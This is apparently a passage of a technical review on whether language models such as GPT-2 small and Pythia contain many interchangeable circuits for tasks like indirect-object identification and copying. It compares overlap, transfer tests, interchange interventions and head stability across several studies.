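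Other pairs of circuits overlap more. In a series of 20 searches with the penalty, the first two circuits share 213 of 1,654 edges, or 13%. Without the penalty, two searches that differed only in their random numbers produced circuits that share 292 of 1,576 edges, or 18.5%. About 27 shared edges would be expected by chance.

Low overlap also doesn't make circuits independent. When Chen and colleagues removed A's edges from the model and kept all the others, accuracy fell to 46%, about chance for a choice between two names, even though 1,193 of B's 1,289 edges remained. Either B can't work without some of the 96 edges it shares with A, or other edges in the model interfere with it. If adding edges to a working circuit never did harm, A would be a blocking set, and every faithful circuit would share at least one edge with it. The completeness term rewards the search for finding edges that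 no other circuit can do without, so it works against the overlap term.

### Twenty searches

Chen and colleagues then ran the search 20 times, with and without the penalty. The table shows the results for IOI.

| | Without penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Edges in all 20 circuits | 20 | 11 |
| Edges in at least one circuit | 6,560 | 7,382 |
| Average edges per circuit | 987 | 929 |
| Average accuracy | 99.95% | 99.59% |

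They found the same pattern in Pythia-160M, although its IOI circuits averaged only about 80% accuracy. They think the shrinking intersection shows that the searches do not converge on a common core.

But the intersection of 20 circuits is a strict measure of overlap, because an edge that independently had a 90% chance of appearing in each circuit would have only a 12% chance of appearing in all 20. Random circuits of this size would almost certainly have no edge common to all 20, so 11 shared edges is far more than expected by chance.

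The number of distinct edges found also suggests that the searches select edges from a limited part of the model. Twenty random circuits of the same average size would cover about 14,300 edges, almost twice as many as the searches with the penalty did. In the searches without the penalty, 723 of the 805 edges in the last circuit had already appeared in earlier circuits.

### A looser behaviour has more circuits

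The other search methods also gave different circuits when Chen and colleagues changed something that shouldn't matter. They shuffled the order in which ACDC visits the heads of each layer, with the threshold fixed. Under resample ablation, the circuits averaged 353 edges, and 174 edges, about half that number, appeared in every circuit. Under zero ablation, the circuits averaged 2,195 edges, and only 302, about a seventh, appeared in every circuit.

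EAP has no random step, but it found different circuits when only the names in the IOI prompts changed, and these circuits overlapped less when EAP could keep more edges. They performed rather poorly on the task, so they are weak evidence that the model has several good circuits for it.

Edge Pruning normally trains a circuit to match the probabilities the model gives to every possible next token. Chen and colleagues compared this with training a circuit only to give the right answer.

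| Task | What the circuit must do | Lowest overlap between two circuits | Average edges | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | Give the right answer | 0.064 | 320 | 98.65% |
| IOI | Match the full output | 0.340 | 499 | 96.95% |
| Docstring | Give the right answer | 0.109 | 1,749 | 99.75% |
| Docstring | Match the full output | 0.344 | 3,428 | 88.25% |

Chance overlap, which increases with circuit size, can't explain the difference for IOI, because random circuits of either size would overlap by less than 1%.

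Chen and colleagues think that matching the full output makes the method look more stable than it is, because the circuit has to keep edges unrelated to the task. They may be right, but training for the right answer also has a weakness, since it doesn't check whether the circuit resembles the model in any other way. A circuit that matches the model's full output must also rank the two names as the model does, except when they are nearly tied. But a circuit can rank the names correctly and get everything else wrong. A looser definition of the behaviour therefore gives a larger circuit class, whose members can differ more.

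The number of circuits GPT-2 small has for IOI therefore depends on what the circuits must reproduce. The count for choosing between two names can be very different from the count for reproducing everything the model predicts after the same prompt.

### The three-edge circuit

Chen and colleagues also tested whether the edges that different IOI circuits share can do the task alone. Under zero ablation, a set of 11 shared edges still had an accuracy of over 90%. They then searched within this set for the smallest circuit that worked, and found one with three edges and an accuracy of 86.7%:

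$$\text{input} \to \text{MLP}_0 \to \text{value input of head 10.7} \to \text{output}.$$

Here $\text{MLP}_0$ is the MLP block in the first layer. Head 10.7 is a surprising choice because it is a negative name mover, a type of head that normally makes the right answer less likely.

The circuit may work by suppressing the name that occurs twice. This is inferred from its connections and from what is known about head 10.7, and no experiment has shown it. *Copy Suppression* studied the same path from a token through $\text{MLP}_0$ and head 10.7 to the output. It found that for 84.7% of the tokens in GPT-2 small's vocabulary, the head's attention to the token puts it among the ten tokens whose logits the head lowers most.

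In the full model, the head's queries and keys make it attend to "Mary". In the three-edge circuit, the head gets no input for its queries or keys, so it should attend to all positions equally. Since "John" occurs twice in the prompt and "Mary" only once, the head should lower John's logit about twice as much as Mary's. "Mary" would then have the higher logit even though no component had identified it.

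If this is right, the circuit should do little better than chance on Nainani and colleagues' prompts where both names occur twice, and should usually output "John" when "Mary" occurs three times. The circuit would also be passing the accuracy test by a method the intact model doesn't use.

Chen and colleagues next removed these edges from the full model, leaving every other edge in place.

| Edges removed from the full model | Accuracy |
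|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Any one | 99.8–99.9% |
| Any two | 31.3–31.6% |
| All three | 31.2% |

They conclude that none of the three edges is indispensable, which is true of the full model. But within the three-edge circuit itself, removing any edge would cut the only path from the input to the output.

The three edges are successive steps on one path, although the drop in accuracy after two removals resembles what would happen if the model needed any two of three interchangeable parts. Once the edge from head 10.7 to the output is gone, the edge from $\text{MLP}_0$ to the head can affect the answer only through what the head sends to a few later components. Neither the connections nor the suppression account explains why removing this second edge lowers accuracy from 99.8% to 31.6%. Chen and colleagues describe the model without all three edges as close to chance, but guessing would give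 50%, while this model's accuracy is 31%, which means it ranks the wrong name above the correct one on more than two-thirds of prompts.

The three edges seem important for the task as a whole. Removing them from the IOI circuits found earlier lowered average accuracy to 52.3%, and when Chen and colleagues excluded them from the search, they found no circuit with an accuracy above 80%. But when they searched for circuits for ABBA and BABA prompts separately, they found sparse ones that worked well without any of the three edges. They take this as evidence that even the three edges together are not essential.

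Another possible explanation is that the separate circuits avoid the three edges by doing an easier task. A circuit for only one kind of prompt could always output the first name (for ABBA) or the second (for BABA), regardless of which name is repeated. It would get every prompt of that kind right and every prompt of the other kind wrong, so its accuracy on an equal mixture would be 50%. Running each circuit on the other kind of prompt would show whether it works this way.

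### What the theorem proves

Chen and colleagues also give a mathematical argument for expecting many circuits. Their theorem treats the effects of edges as additive. Let $J_e(x)$ be what edge $e$ contributes to the logits on prompt $x$. The theorem assumes that there are two sets of edges, $E_A$ and $E_B$, with little overlap and nearly equal totals:

$$\max_x \left\lVert \sum_{e\in E_A} J_e(x) - \sum_{e\in E_B} J_e(x)\right\rVert_\infty \le \delta.$$

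The theorem assumes that the two totals differ by at most $\delta$ for any token on any prompt. It also assumes that the full model's logit for its top answer exceeds the logit for every other answer by at least $\gamma$, and that running a circuit instead of the full model changes no logit by more than $\delta$, where $\delta < \gamma/2$. The top answer's logit can then fall by at most $\delta$ and any other answer's logit can rise by at most $\delta$, so the top answer stays ahead and both circuits give the same answers as the model.

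The theorem assumes that two such sets exist and doesn't prove it. It also assumes that circuits stay close to the full model, which alone implies that they are faithful.

The argument that matching sets exist is separate, and relies on counting circuits and the small steps their totals can fall on. If enough circuits fall on the same step, at least two of them must overlap little.

Whether this guarantee holds depends on how many prompts and logits the circuits have to match on. GPT-2 small's graph contains about $10^{1937}$ circuits of 1,000 edges. Suppose researchers compare only the logit difference, and no edge can change it by more than the tolerance on any prompt. The total effect of 1,000 edges then falls on one of 2,001 steps for each prompt, so there are $2001^n$ possible results for $n$ prompts. This exceeds the number of circuits before $n$ reaches 600, and the guarantee no longer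 holds. The proof uses a simpler graph with one edge for each head and MLP block, or 156 in GPT-2 small, and the guarantee for that graph holds only up to about 20 prompts. If circuits have to match on the logits of all 50,257 tokens, neither graph guarantees a match on even one prompt.

Matching circuits may still exist beyond these limits. But the counting shows only that two circuits match each other, and both could be far from the full model. The circuits that Chen and colleagues found are better evidence than the theorem.

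### How much depends on the prompts

In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) treat a circuit as an estimate from a sample. They measured the exact effect of every edge in GPT-2 small on individual IOI prompts. For a typical edge, the standard deviation across prompts was about half the mean. With EAP's estimates, the standard deviation was often larger than the mean, so the approximation adds noise to effects that already vary.

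Méloux and colleagues ran EAP-IG on 100 resampled versions of each dataset, using three tasks and three models. The resulting circuits had an average overlap of 0.561, compared with 0.790 for new datasets of the same kind and 0.799 for paraphrased prompts. Resampling changed the circuits more than paraphrasing did, perhaps partly because a resampled dataset repeats some prompts and leaves out about 37% of them, so it contains less information than a new one. The paraphrasing average also covers only two of the three tasks.

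Many of these circuits were poor explanations. Circuits from resampled data gave a different answer from the model on 44% of prompts on average. In a comparison of seven settings on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, two IOI circuits had an overlap of only 0.071, but both disagreed with the model on more than two-thirds of prompts, so they don't count as two members of a circuit class.

On a task that asks for a later year than one in the prompt, two settings of the search produced circuits of 10 and 28 edges that shared only three edges. Each circuit disagreed with the model on about 20% of prompts, so a researcher who accepted that error rate would accept both.

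A better way of scoring edges can remove some of the instability. EAP-IG multiplies the average gradient by the total change in an edge's value between the two prompts. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, instead multiply the gradient at each step by the change that happens in that step:

$$s_e = \sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\frac{\partial M(x^k)}{\partial a_e}\left(a_e^{k+1}-a_e^k\right).$$

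If most of the change happens early, the early gradients count most. The circuits this method found on different samples of prompts overlapped at least as much as those from EAP-IG and were about as faithful.

Better scoring did not remove the differences between sentence templates. Wu and colleagues found a circuit for each of 1,000 prompts in a task of matching verbs to singular or plural nouns. In GPT-2 small, the templates fell into two groups, and circuits overlapped substantially within each group but hardly at all between them. IOI and the task about years also showed differences between templates. In one case, Wu and colleagues used a circuit from one prompt to push the model towards plural verbs on another, but the model moved towards singular verbs instead.

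Random noise wouldn't sort circuits by template, so this sorting is good evidence that the model processes some prompts differently. It is not evidence that the circuits are interchangeable. If each circuit works only on its own group of templates, neither can replace the other, and a search that averages over both groups may return a mixture of the two circuits.

### Whole components and single neurons

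How much two circuits seem to have in common also depends on whether edges or nodes are compared. Chen and colleagues' circuits A and B share only 4.1% of their edges, but 64.2% of the heads, MLP blocks and other nodes that appear in either. The node overlap doesn't mean that they share a mechanism, because each circuit contains about 70% of all the nodes, and random selections of the same sizes would overlap by about 54%.

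Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, compared six tasks in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. For each of 1,000 prompts per task, they scored the model's parts with either EAP-IG or another attribution method, RelP, and selected the top 10%. A task's circuit consisted of the parts selected for at least half of its prompts. They built one set of circuits from whole heads and MLP blocks and another from single MLP neurons.

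| | Heads and MLP blocks | MLP neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Median share of a prompt's circuit that is in the task's circuit (EAP-IG) | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| Same, for RelP | 78.4% | 4.5% |
| Extra accuracy lost from removing a task's own circuit instead of another task's (EAP-IG) | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |
| Same, for RelP | 5.4 points | 26.8 points |

Circuits of whole components are consistent from prompt to prompt, but they are not specific to a task. Circuits found with EAP-IG for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56 on average, and removing one task's circuit reduced performance on another task about as much as on its own. Neuron circuits hardly overlapped between tasks, except for two sets of science questions from the same benchmark, but most of the neurons selected for one prompt did not recur across the task.

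In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components appeared in the circuits for all six tasks. Fourteen were MLP blocks and three were attention heads, one of which attended mostly to the start of the text. The model may need these components for almost any task. If so, finding one of them in two IOI circuits is poor evidence that the circuits do the task in the same way.

The choice of search method affected which components the circuits contained more than the choice of task did. For the same task, the component circuits found by EAP-IG and RelP had an overlap of only 0.23, less than half the overlap between EAP-IG circuits for different tasks.

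### Many mechanisms or an unstable search

An unstable search can explain why two runs return different circuits, but not why both circuits work. If only one circuit could do the task, any other circuit a run returned would fail. Instability is enough to explain the many circuits found by Méloux and colleagues that do fail. Chen and colleagues' IOI circuits pass the accuracy test, so many circuits can pass that test, even if the search is unreliable.

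Low overlap between circuits doesn't show that the model has many mechanisms. An average IOI circuit has over 900 edges, but 11 edges shared by different circuits are enough for over 90% accuracy. Most of the other edges can contribute little to accuracy, yet they almost entirely determine the overlap. Two circuits that relied on the same 96 edges and each contained 1,100 unnecessary ones would overlap by about 4%, as A and B do. A shared core would also explain why removing A stops the model from doing the task even though most of B remains. For IOI under zero ablation, the results fit a shared core surrounded by edges that vary between circuits at least as well as they fit many separate mechanisms. Comparing strictly minimal circuits would be a better test, but the search doesn't guarantee that the circuits it finds are minimal.

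Chen and colleagues argue that their circuits differ from backup heads because all of the circuits are active while the model runs normally. Their accuracy test can't establish this, because it turns off everything outside the circuit being tested. The three-edge circuit, for example, probably uses head 10.7 in a way the intact model does not.

*Explanation Multiplicity* reports results that seem to favour many mechanisms. It tried 15,840 combinations of settings on IOI, and 7,561 of them returned a circuit. The median pair of circuits shared 4% of their edges. Circuits also got the same prompts right hardly more often than expected by chance, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.015 (0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement). However, a third of the circuits had only 10 edges, and circuits of the least accurate sizes did little better than guessing, so much of the disagreement was between circuits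 that can't do the task. Kappa stayed below 0.05 even for sizes with an accuracy of about 95%, which suggests that good circuits also fail on different prompts.

A stable search doesn't show that a circuit is unique. *Certified Circuits* combines the results of 1,000 searches, each with random deletions from the data. For image recognition, repeating the whole procedure with different random numbers gave circuits with an average overlap of 0.973. This shows that careful averaging can remove a lot of noise. But a search that always breaks ties the same way will return the same circuit each time, even if another would work equally well.

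When circuits had to match the model's full output, the lowest overlap Edge Pruning gave was 0.340, which may be the strongest evidence for a class of different circuits. A loose definition of the task can't explain this low overlap, but unnecessary edges could account for some of the difference. Counting shared edges can't show how much of it they explain because, as Bayat Makou and colleagues argue, two circuits with different edges may still carry out the same computation.

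## Testing whether different circuits compute the same thing

High overlap can also mislead, because two circuits made of the same heads may carry out different computations. A more direct method is a transfer test, in which a researcher finds a circuit on one set of inputs and runs it on another. Bayat Makou and colleagues based a large experiment on such tests.

### Copying common and rare words

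Their main task requires only copying. Each prompt contains five unrelated words, then a target word, ten more words as a distraction, and finally the first five words again. The model should then output the target word. The rule doesn't depend on which words are used, so the researchers could change them without changing the task.

The researchers sorted words into four bands by how often they occur in the Pile, the text used to train the Pythia models. Within a band, the most common words are about 3.5 times as frequent as the rarest. Four conditions each used words from a single band, with 703 words per band and the same mix of word lengths. A fifth condition, the control, used words from all four bands, and common words were drawn more often. The researchers ran ACDC with resample ablation on five Pythia models, from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. They ran each search three times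 with newly drawn words, which produced 75 circuits.

The four larger models got at least 92.9% of prompts right in every condition. Pythia-70M got only 30% right in the rarest band and 67% in the most common, so its circuits are less informative. Removing a circuit's edges from the full model cut accuracy to zero for 69 of the 75 circuits and to less than 0.5% for the other six, so each circuit is close to being a blocking set.

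| Model | Overlap, same band | Overlap, different bands | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.795 | 0.763 | 0.032 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.589 | 0.557 | 0.032 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.446 | 0.430 | 0.016 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.478 | 0.465 | 0.013 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 | 0.019 |

Circuits from the same band overlap slightly more than circuits from different bands in every model, and the confidence intervals exclude zero. In the four larger models, circuits for rare words also have more edges. These differences are small compared with those between repeated searches on one band, so they may not mean that a model has partly separate machinery for common and rare words. In Pythia-1.4B, two searches on the same band disagree about more than 60% of the edges that either one finds.

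### Running each circuit on the other bands

To measure what a band's own edges contribute, Bayat Makou and colleagues started with the core of edges that appear in all five conditions, then added the edges specific to one band. Let $\Delta_b$ be the resulting gain in accuracy on band $b$ itself, and $\Delta_{b\to b'}$ the gain on another condition $b'$. The transfer efficiency is the average gain elsewhere divided by the gain at home:

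$$\mathrm{TE}(b) = \frac{\frac{1}{4}\sum_{b'\neq b}\Delta_{b\to b'}}{\Delta_b}.$$

A value of 1 means the edges raise accuracy on other words as much as on their own, and a value near 0 means they raise it only on their own. In Pythia-1.4B, the added edges raised accuracy by 75.6 points on their own band and 73.3 points on the other bands, an efficiency of 97.0%. Pythia-70M had the lowest efficiency, 81.4%. Adding the same number of random edges raised accuracy by only 1 to 3 points.

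The paper describes the added edges as ones found in a single condition, but its numbers don't fit that. The gains equal the whole difference between the core and the full circuit, while a separate analysis found that edges from a single condition contribute almost nothing. The researchers probably added all of a circuit's edges outside the core, including many that several bands share. If so, transfer efficiency measures how well whole circuits work on other bands after subtracting the core's performance alone. The results are still good evidence that the circuits can replace one another, but weak evidence about edges unique to one band.

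The results also differ by direction, which the average does not show. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits for the two rarer bands scored 92.1% on the two more common ones, but circuits for the more common bands scored only 71.7% on the rarer ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this to size, since the larger circuits for rare words contain most of the edges in the smaller ones. A researcher with a strict tolerance would accept only the rare-word circuits as replacements.

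A small advantage of 1.6 to 2.9 points remained for a circuit's own band. Bayat Makou and colleagues consider it a side effect of resample ablation because it disappeared under zero ablation. However, in the three largest models, the circuits barely worked under zero ablation, gaining at most 0.4 points on any band, so an advantage could hardly have shown up. Under mean ablation, the estimated advantage in these models was larger, at 4.8 to 6.9 points, but not statistically significant. The circuits may therefore still specialise weakly by word frequency.

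In the four larger models, pairs of circuits were both right or both wrong on 78% to 93% of prompts. This doesn't show that the circuits fail on the same prompts, because their accuracy alone could produce similar agreement. The circuits' average accuracy in these models ranged from about 88% to 96%. If their mistakes were unrelated, two circuits that are each right 88% of the time would agree on 79% of prompts, and two that are each right 96% of the time would agree on 92%.

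Repeated searches on the same band gave the clearest case of circuits with different edges performing almost equally well. In Pythia-1.4B, only 21% to 27% of circuit edges recurred in all three searches on a band. Yet across the five models, a circuit's score on the words from another search was 99.0% to 101.7% of its score on the words from its own search.

### Edges shared by all circuits and edges shared by most

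The core shared by all five conditions is a poor circuit by itself. It recovers 71.4% of the full circuit's accuracy in Pythia-70M and only 13.7% in Pythia-1.4B. Adding the edges found in three or four of the five conditions closes at least 99% of the remaining gap in every model above 70 million parameters.

Interchangeable parts can explain why these two cores perform so differently. Suppose edges A and B can do the same job, and the search keeps A in four conditions and B in the fifth. The core shared by all five conditions then contains neither edge, so nothing in it does the job, although every circuit has an edge that does. The core shared by most conditions contains A. The intersection of many circuits can therefore fail even when they all carry out the same computation. This also limits what we can conclude from the shrinking intersection in Chen and colleagues' IOI searches.

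The core shared by all conditions contains recognisable parts of a copying mechanism. Previous-token heads are more common in it than elsewhere, and in Pythia-1.4B it includes all 25 heads that attend from the end of the prompt to the answer. Depending on the model, 57% to 82% of the core's edges appeared in all three repeats, compared with 1% to 2% of the edges found in a single condition. Most of these edges come from or lead to attention heads, often ones that attend to the start of the text or spread their attention widely.

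### Keeping connections or keeping whole components

All these scores come from edge-level evaluation, which keeps only the connections that the search selected. Source-level evaluation is more lenient. If a circuit includes a connection from head A to head B, source-level evaluation keeps all of A's connections to later components, including those the search removed.

The accuracy of the core shared by all conditions depends heavily on whether it is tested at edge level or source level. It is between 12% and 62% at edge level and between 51% and 99% at source level. The gap is 22 points in Pythia-70M and 85 points in Pythia-1.4B, where the core can barely copy with only its own edges but copies almost perfectly when its components keep their other connections.

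Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend edge-level scores as the main measure, and these are the right test of a claim about connections. A source-level score, measured with all of a head's connections kept, is a fair test if the claim is only that certain heads are enough for a task, but it shouldn't be used to support a list of edges. A substitution test is also easier to pass at source level, because the new head may succeed through connections that the proposed circuit doesn't contain.

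### Swapping internal values between prompts

Bayat Makou and colleagues also carried out interchange interventions on the full models. They took the residual stream at the end of a prompt from one band, inserted it while the model processed a prompt from another band, and checked whether the model gave the first prompt's target word. At the most effective layer, it did so at least 94% of the time for every pair of bands in the four larger models. The success rates of swaps between bands and swaps within a band differed by at most 0.4 points.

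They take this as evidence that the bands share a computation, but the most effective layers are late ones, such as layer 23 in a 24-layer model. By then the residual stream at the end of the prompt probably contains the answer, so inserting it would change the output however the model had found that answer. The result shows that the model represents its answers in the same form for common and rare words, but it could still reach them in different ways.

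The models do process rare words differently in one respect, needing more layers to reach a final prediction. When the researchers decoded a prediction from the residual stream after each layer, the prediction settled 61% to 72% of the way through the layers for common words and 78% to 90% for rare ones. The extracted circuits showed almost the same delay as the full models.

### A task with two different rules

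High transfer would mean little if the method always produced it. To check whether it does, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules. The first word of the prompt determines which rule applies. Under one rule, the model must copy the word that followed an earlier occurrence of the final word. Under the other, it must ignore the rest of the prompt and answer from a table of word pairs memorised during training.

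Seven models learned both rules. In six of them, ablating attention heads damaged copying but not recall of the table, while ablating MLP blocks damaged recall but not copying. The researchers therefore knew before searching for circuits that the two rules depended on different components in these models. They then applied the same search and transfer test to all six.

| | Copying, different word bands | Two different rules |
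|---|---|---|
| Overlap within a condition | 0.385 to 0.795 | 0.789 |
| Overlap between conditions | 0.366 to 0.763 | 0.211 |
| Transfer efficiency | 81.4% to 97.0% | −5.6% |

The negative efficiency means that edges for one rule slightly reduced accuracy on the other. The test can therefore detect a real difference, at least when it is this large. But the researchers selected models in which one rule relied on attention heads and the other on MLP blocks. Two mechanisms that share most of their heads would be harder to separate. Bayat Makou and colleagues also acknowledge that success on this task doesn't guarantee success with mechanisms that arise naturally in language models.

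### Subject–verb agreement

In a second experiment, the models had to choose "is" or "are" to match the subject of a sentence when a noun of the opposite number stood closer to the verb. The experiment produced another 75 circuits. Among the three bands with matching word lengths, transfer efficiency was between 94% and 99%, and circuits from different bands overlapped about as much as circuits from repeated searches. The edges found in at least three of the five conditions recovered 99.6% to 103.8% of the circuits' accuracy on average.

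In one model, Pythia-410M, circuits had a statistically significant advantage of 1.9 points on their own band. Circuits for rarer nouns were not consistently larger, and the asymmetry in transfer reversed in four of the five models. This supports the view that circuit size caused the asymmetry in the copying task.

Bayat Makou and colleagues limit their conclusions to one family of models, two simple tasks and variation in word frequency. Their transfer test for copying could easily miss an advantage below about 1.3 to 2.6 points, depending on the model. ACDC keeps or removes an edge at every position in the prompt at once, so the test can't detect when two frequency bands use the same edge at different positions. They conclude that searches are unstable and that several subgraphs can perform the same function. They leave open whether the models contain several independent pathways, because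 testing this would require targeted ablation of several circuits.

### When the prompt changes the circuit

IOI provides a possible case of real differences within one task. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, traced a separate circuit for each prompt by working out why each head attends where it does. Before normalisation across positions, a head's attention score from position $d$ to position $s$ is

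$$x_d^{\top}\,\Omega\,x_s=\sum_k \sigma_k\,(x_d^{\top}u_k)(v_k^{\top}x_s), \qquad \Omega=W_QW_K^{\top}.$$

The matrix $\Omega$ combines the head's query and key weights, and the right-hand side splits it into separate channels. A channel with a large weight $\sigma_k$ raises the score when one position contains the direction $u_k$ and the other contains $v_k$. The method, called ACC++, measures what each earlier component wrote in each of these directions. It ranks these signals by their estimated effect on the head's attention and removes them in order until the attention falls below a threshold. The removed signals become edges of the circuit, and the method then repeats this for the heads that sent them. ACC++ needs only one run of the model and no corrupted prompt.

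In GPT-2 small, the resulting circuits formed two groups, one for ABBA prompts and one for BABA prompts. In Pythia-160M, they formed smaller groups based on sentence wording. The two groups in GPT-2 small share many heads, but name mover head 9.9 receives different signals in each group at the end of the prompt, and the cosine similarity between these signals is negative.

Franco and colleagues used another language model to describe the signals. In a BABA prompt about Jack and Kelly, where Kelly is the answer, four heads mark "Kelly" with a signal described as "second item in a parallel pair", and head 9.9 attends to the marked name. This can't work for ABBA prompts, where the answer comes first. In those prompts, head 9.9 receives signals described more generally as related to repeated or parallel structures. Franco and colleagues conclude that the model uses different mechanisms to find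 the name in the two kinds of prompt.

The researchers acknowledge that these descriptions are suggestive rather than conclusive. For GPT-2 small, 63% of the signals had a description that fitted the signal's strongest examples significantly better than it fitted random text. The method also doesn't trace what caused an MLP block to send a signal.

The opposite signals at head 9.9 could also come from a single algorithm. Suppose one mechanism identifies which name occurs twice and then signals whether the head should attend to the first or the second name in the pair. It would send one signal for ABBA and a contrasting one for BABA, so the two signals could be different values of the same variable.

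A similar experiment compared circuits for English, Spanish, French and Portuguese prompts in mGPT, a multilingual model. The circuits grouped first by the order of the names and then by language. More closely related languages had more similar circuits, with a correlation of 0.88 between circuit distance and genetic distance, though across only six pairs of languages. The components were largely the same, but many signals depended on the language. A list of shared heads would not have shown this difference, though the signals in different languages could still be part of the same algorithm.

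### Evidence that would separate the possibilities

Two circuits with different edges may be versions of one mechanism, separate mechanisms for different inputs, or separate mechanisms that both work on the same inputs. Each case should produce a different pattern of results.

| Test | One mechanism | Separate mechanisms for different inputs | Separate mechanisms for the same inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
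| Run each circuit on the other's inputs | Works | Fails | Works |
| Insert an intermediate value from one circuit into the other | Changes the answer as the common algorithm predicts | No predictable change | No predictable change |
| Try new inputs on which the proposed algorithms disagree | Same answers | Different answers | Different answers |

A transfer test can reveal separate mechanisms for different inputs, but it can't distinguish one mechanism from two that both solve the whole task. For example, sorting a list and counting how often each number appears can both show whether the list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. If a model contained a circuit for each method, both circuits would pass every transfer test on such lists. The high transfer in the Pythia models is therefore stronger evidence against specialisation by word frequency than for a single copying algorithm.

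Swapping intermediate values between prompts is a stricter test, provided the swap happens before the model has computed its answer. For IOI, a researcher could take the signal that reaches head 9.9 on a BABA prompt and insert it on an ABBA prompt. If the head's attention switched to the second name in the pair, the two signals would probably be values of one variable. If its attention became erratic, separate mechanisms would be more likely. Franco and colleagues compared the signals but did not test whether circuits from one group work on the other.

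The evidence for several mechanisms would be strongest if, as in the two-rule task, the circuits overlapped little, there was almost no transfer between them, and an independent ablation showed that different components matter. Good transfer, successful swaps of intermediate values, and the same errors on unusual inputs would together be the strongest evidence for a single mechanism.

### Heads that change jobs during training

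Circuits can also be compared within one model at different points in training. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) examined copies of Pythia models saved during training on 300 billion tokens. In Pythia-160M, head 4.6 became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped being one at about 30 billion. Head 5.9 was the model's main successor head, a type that continues sequences such as days of the week. It lost this role towards the end of training, as head 11.0 took on more of it. The model's performance remained stable through these changes.

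Tigges and colleagues also tested whether the IOI algorithm had changed as heads changed roles. At each stage, they identified the relevant heads again and used path patching to measure three links between them. For each link, they divided the effect of ablating the expected heads by the effect of ablating every component that could feed the same step. Name movers and copy suppression heads accounted for more than 70% of the effect on the answer, and the scores for links earlier in the circuit were generally above 50%. None of the scores shifted dramatically when individual heads changed roles. Results were similar in models with up to 2.8 billion parameters.

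This is good evidence that a function can move from one head to another while the circuit's broad organisation stays the same. It doesn't show that the two heads could replace each other in the finished model, because the weights changed between the measurements. The scores are also rather coarse, and would stay high if the same types of head started exchanging different information, which is the kind of difference Franco and colleagues report between prompts. Tigges and colleagues add that more complex tasks might allow a greater variety of algorithms.

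### The same model trained again

Training a model again from different random starting weights is another way to see which heads are accidental. Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, did this for 26 configurations of small GPT-like models. They trained 50 copies of each model with two, four or eight layers and five copies of each version of GPT-2 small. Since the number of a head within its layer is arbitrary, they compared each head with every head in the same layer of another copy and kept the best match. The stability of head $h$ in copy $m$ is

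$$S_h=\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{n\neq m}\max_{h'}\,\bar{s}_n(h,h'),$$

where $N$ is the number of copies and $\bar{s}_n(h,h')$ is the average cosine similarity between the attention patterns of $h$ and head $h'$ in copy $n$.

Heads in the middle layers were the least stable. In one eight-layer model, average stability fell from 1.0 in the first layer to about 0.70 in the fifth. In models with eight or twelve layers, the least stable layer was between 40% and 80% of the way through the model. In GPT-2 small, that range includes all the induction and S-inhibition heads of the published IOI circuit, so these may be among the hardest parts to find again in a newly trained copy.

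Longer prompts reduced stability. Training with AdamW, an optimisation method that keeps weights from growing too large, improved stability in deeper models with almost no change in performance. Bali and colleagues also found that in later layers, less stable heads tended to matter more, but the correlations were small and noisy.

The residual stream was more similar between copies than the attention heads were, which could explain how different heads produce similar outputs. However, Bali and colleagues used different similarity measures for the stream and the heads, and the stream measure ignores rotations, so the gap between the two scores is hard to interpret. The head measure also compares only where heads attend, so two heads with a stability score of 1 could still write different information.

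### Five ways for circuits to correspond

Results like these show that "the same circuit" can mean several things. Trott separates five respects in which circuits in two models can correspond:

| Respect | What has to match |
|---|---|
| Functional | The job that the components do |
| Developmental | When they appear during training |
| Positional | Which layer, or how far through the model, they are in |
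| Relational | Which other components they work with |
| Configurational | The region or structure they occupy in the space of weights or activations |

He tested two of these on previous-token heads, using nine training runs for each of four Pythia sizes. The heads appeared at nearly the same time in every run, after about 1,000 training steps (about 2 billion tokens). Their growth curves had an average correlation of 0.99 between runs of the same size and 0.95 between sizes, though larger models developed the heads slightly earlier and more sharply. The heads' positions were much less consistent. In the smallest model, they tended to form in layer 3 in some runs and in layer 4 in others.

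One objection is that function alone should decide whether two circuits are the same. Trott agrees that function is probably the only respect in which they must match, but thinks that comparing them in other respects can strengthen the case and reveal informative differences. For interchangeable heads in a single model, functional and relational correspondence matter most, and when the heads appeared during training doesn't directly matter. Trott's experiment measured only attention patterns, so it doesn't establish that the heads he matched have the same function.

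### Comparing algorithms without naming them

Functional correspondence is hard to test when nobody knows exactly what algorithm a model uses. Sun and Toneva avoid this problem by using a definition of equivalence that compares the models that implement each interpretation. In practice, they create altered versions of a model by changing components outside its circuit, which should leave its algorithm intact.

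Their procedure then works in rounds:

1. Take two versions of model 1 and two versions of model 2.
2. Score a point if the two versions of model 1 are at least as close to each other as one of them is to a version of model 2.
3. Score a second point if the same holds with the models' roles reversed.

Closeness depends on how well a linear transformation can turn the internal values of one version into those of the other. After $n$ rounds and $s$ points, the result is

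$$\text{congruity}=1-\left|\frac{s}{n}-1\right|.$$

If the models have the same interpretation, versions of one should be no closer to each other than to versions of the other. The procedure then scores each point about half the time, so $s$ is about $n$ and congruity is about 1. If the interpretations differ clearly, it scores both points in every round, so $s$ is $2n$ and congruity is 0.

Sun and Toneva applied this to IOI in GPT-2 small, GPT-2 medium and several Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters. They made ten versions of each model and compared them on 200 sentences. Average congruity was 0.73 within one family and 0.92 within the other, but only 0.13 between the two. This matches earlier findings, including those of Tigges and colleagues, that circuits are similar within each family but differ between them. For example, copy suppression heads in the Pythia circuit help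 by lowering the wrong name's score, while similar heads in GPT-2 small lower the right name's score.

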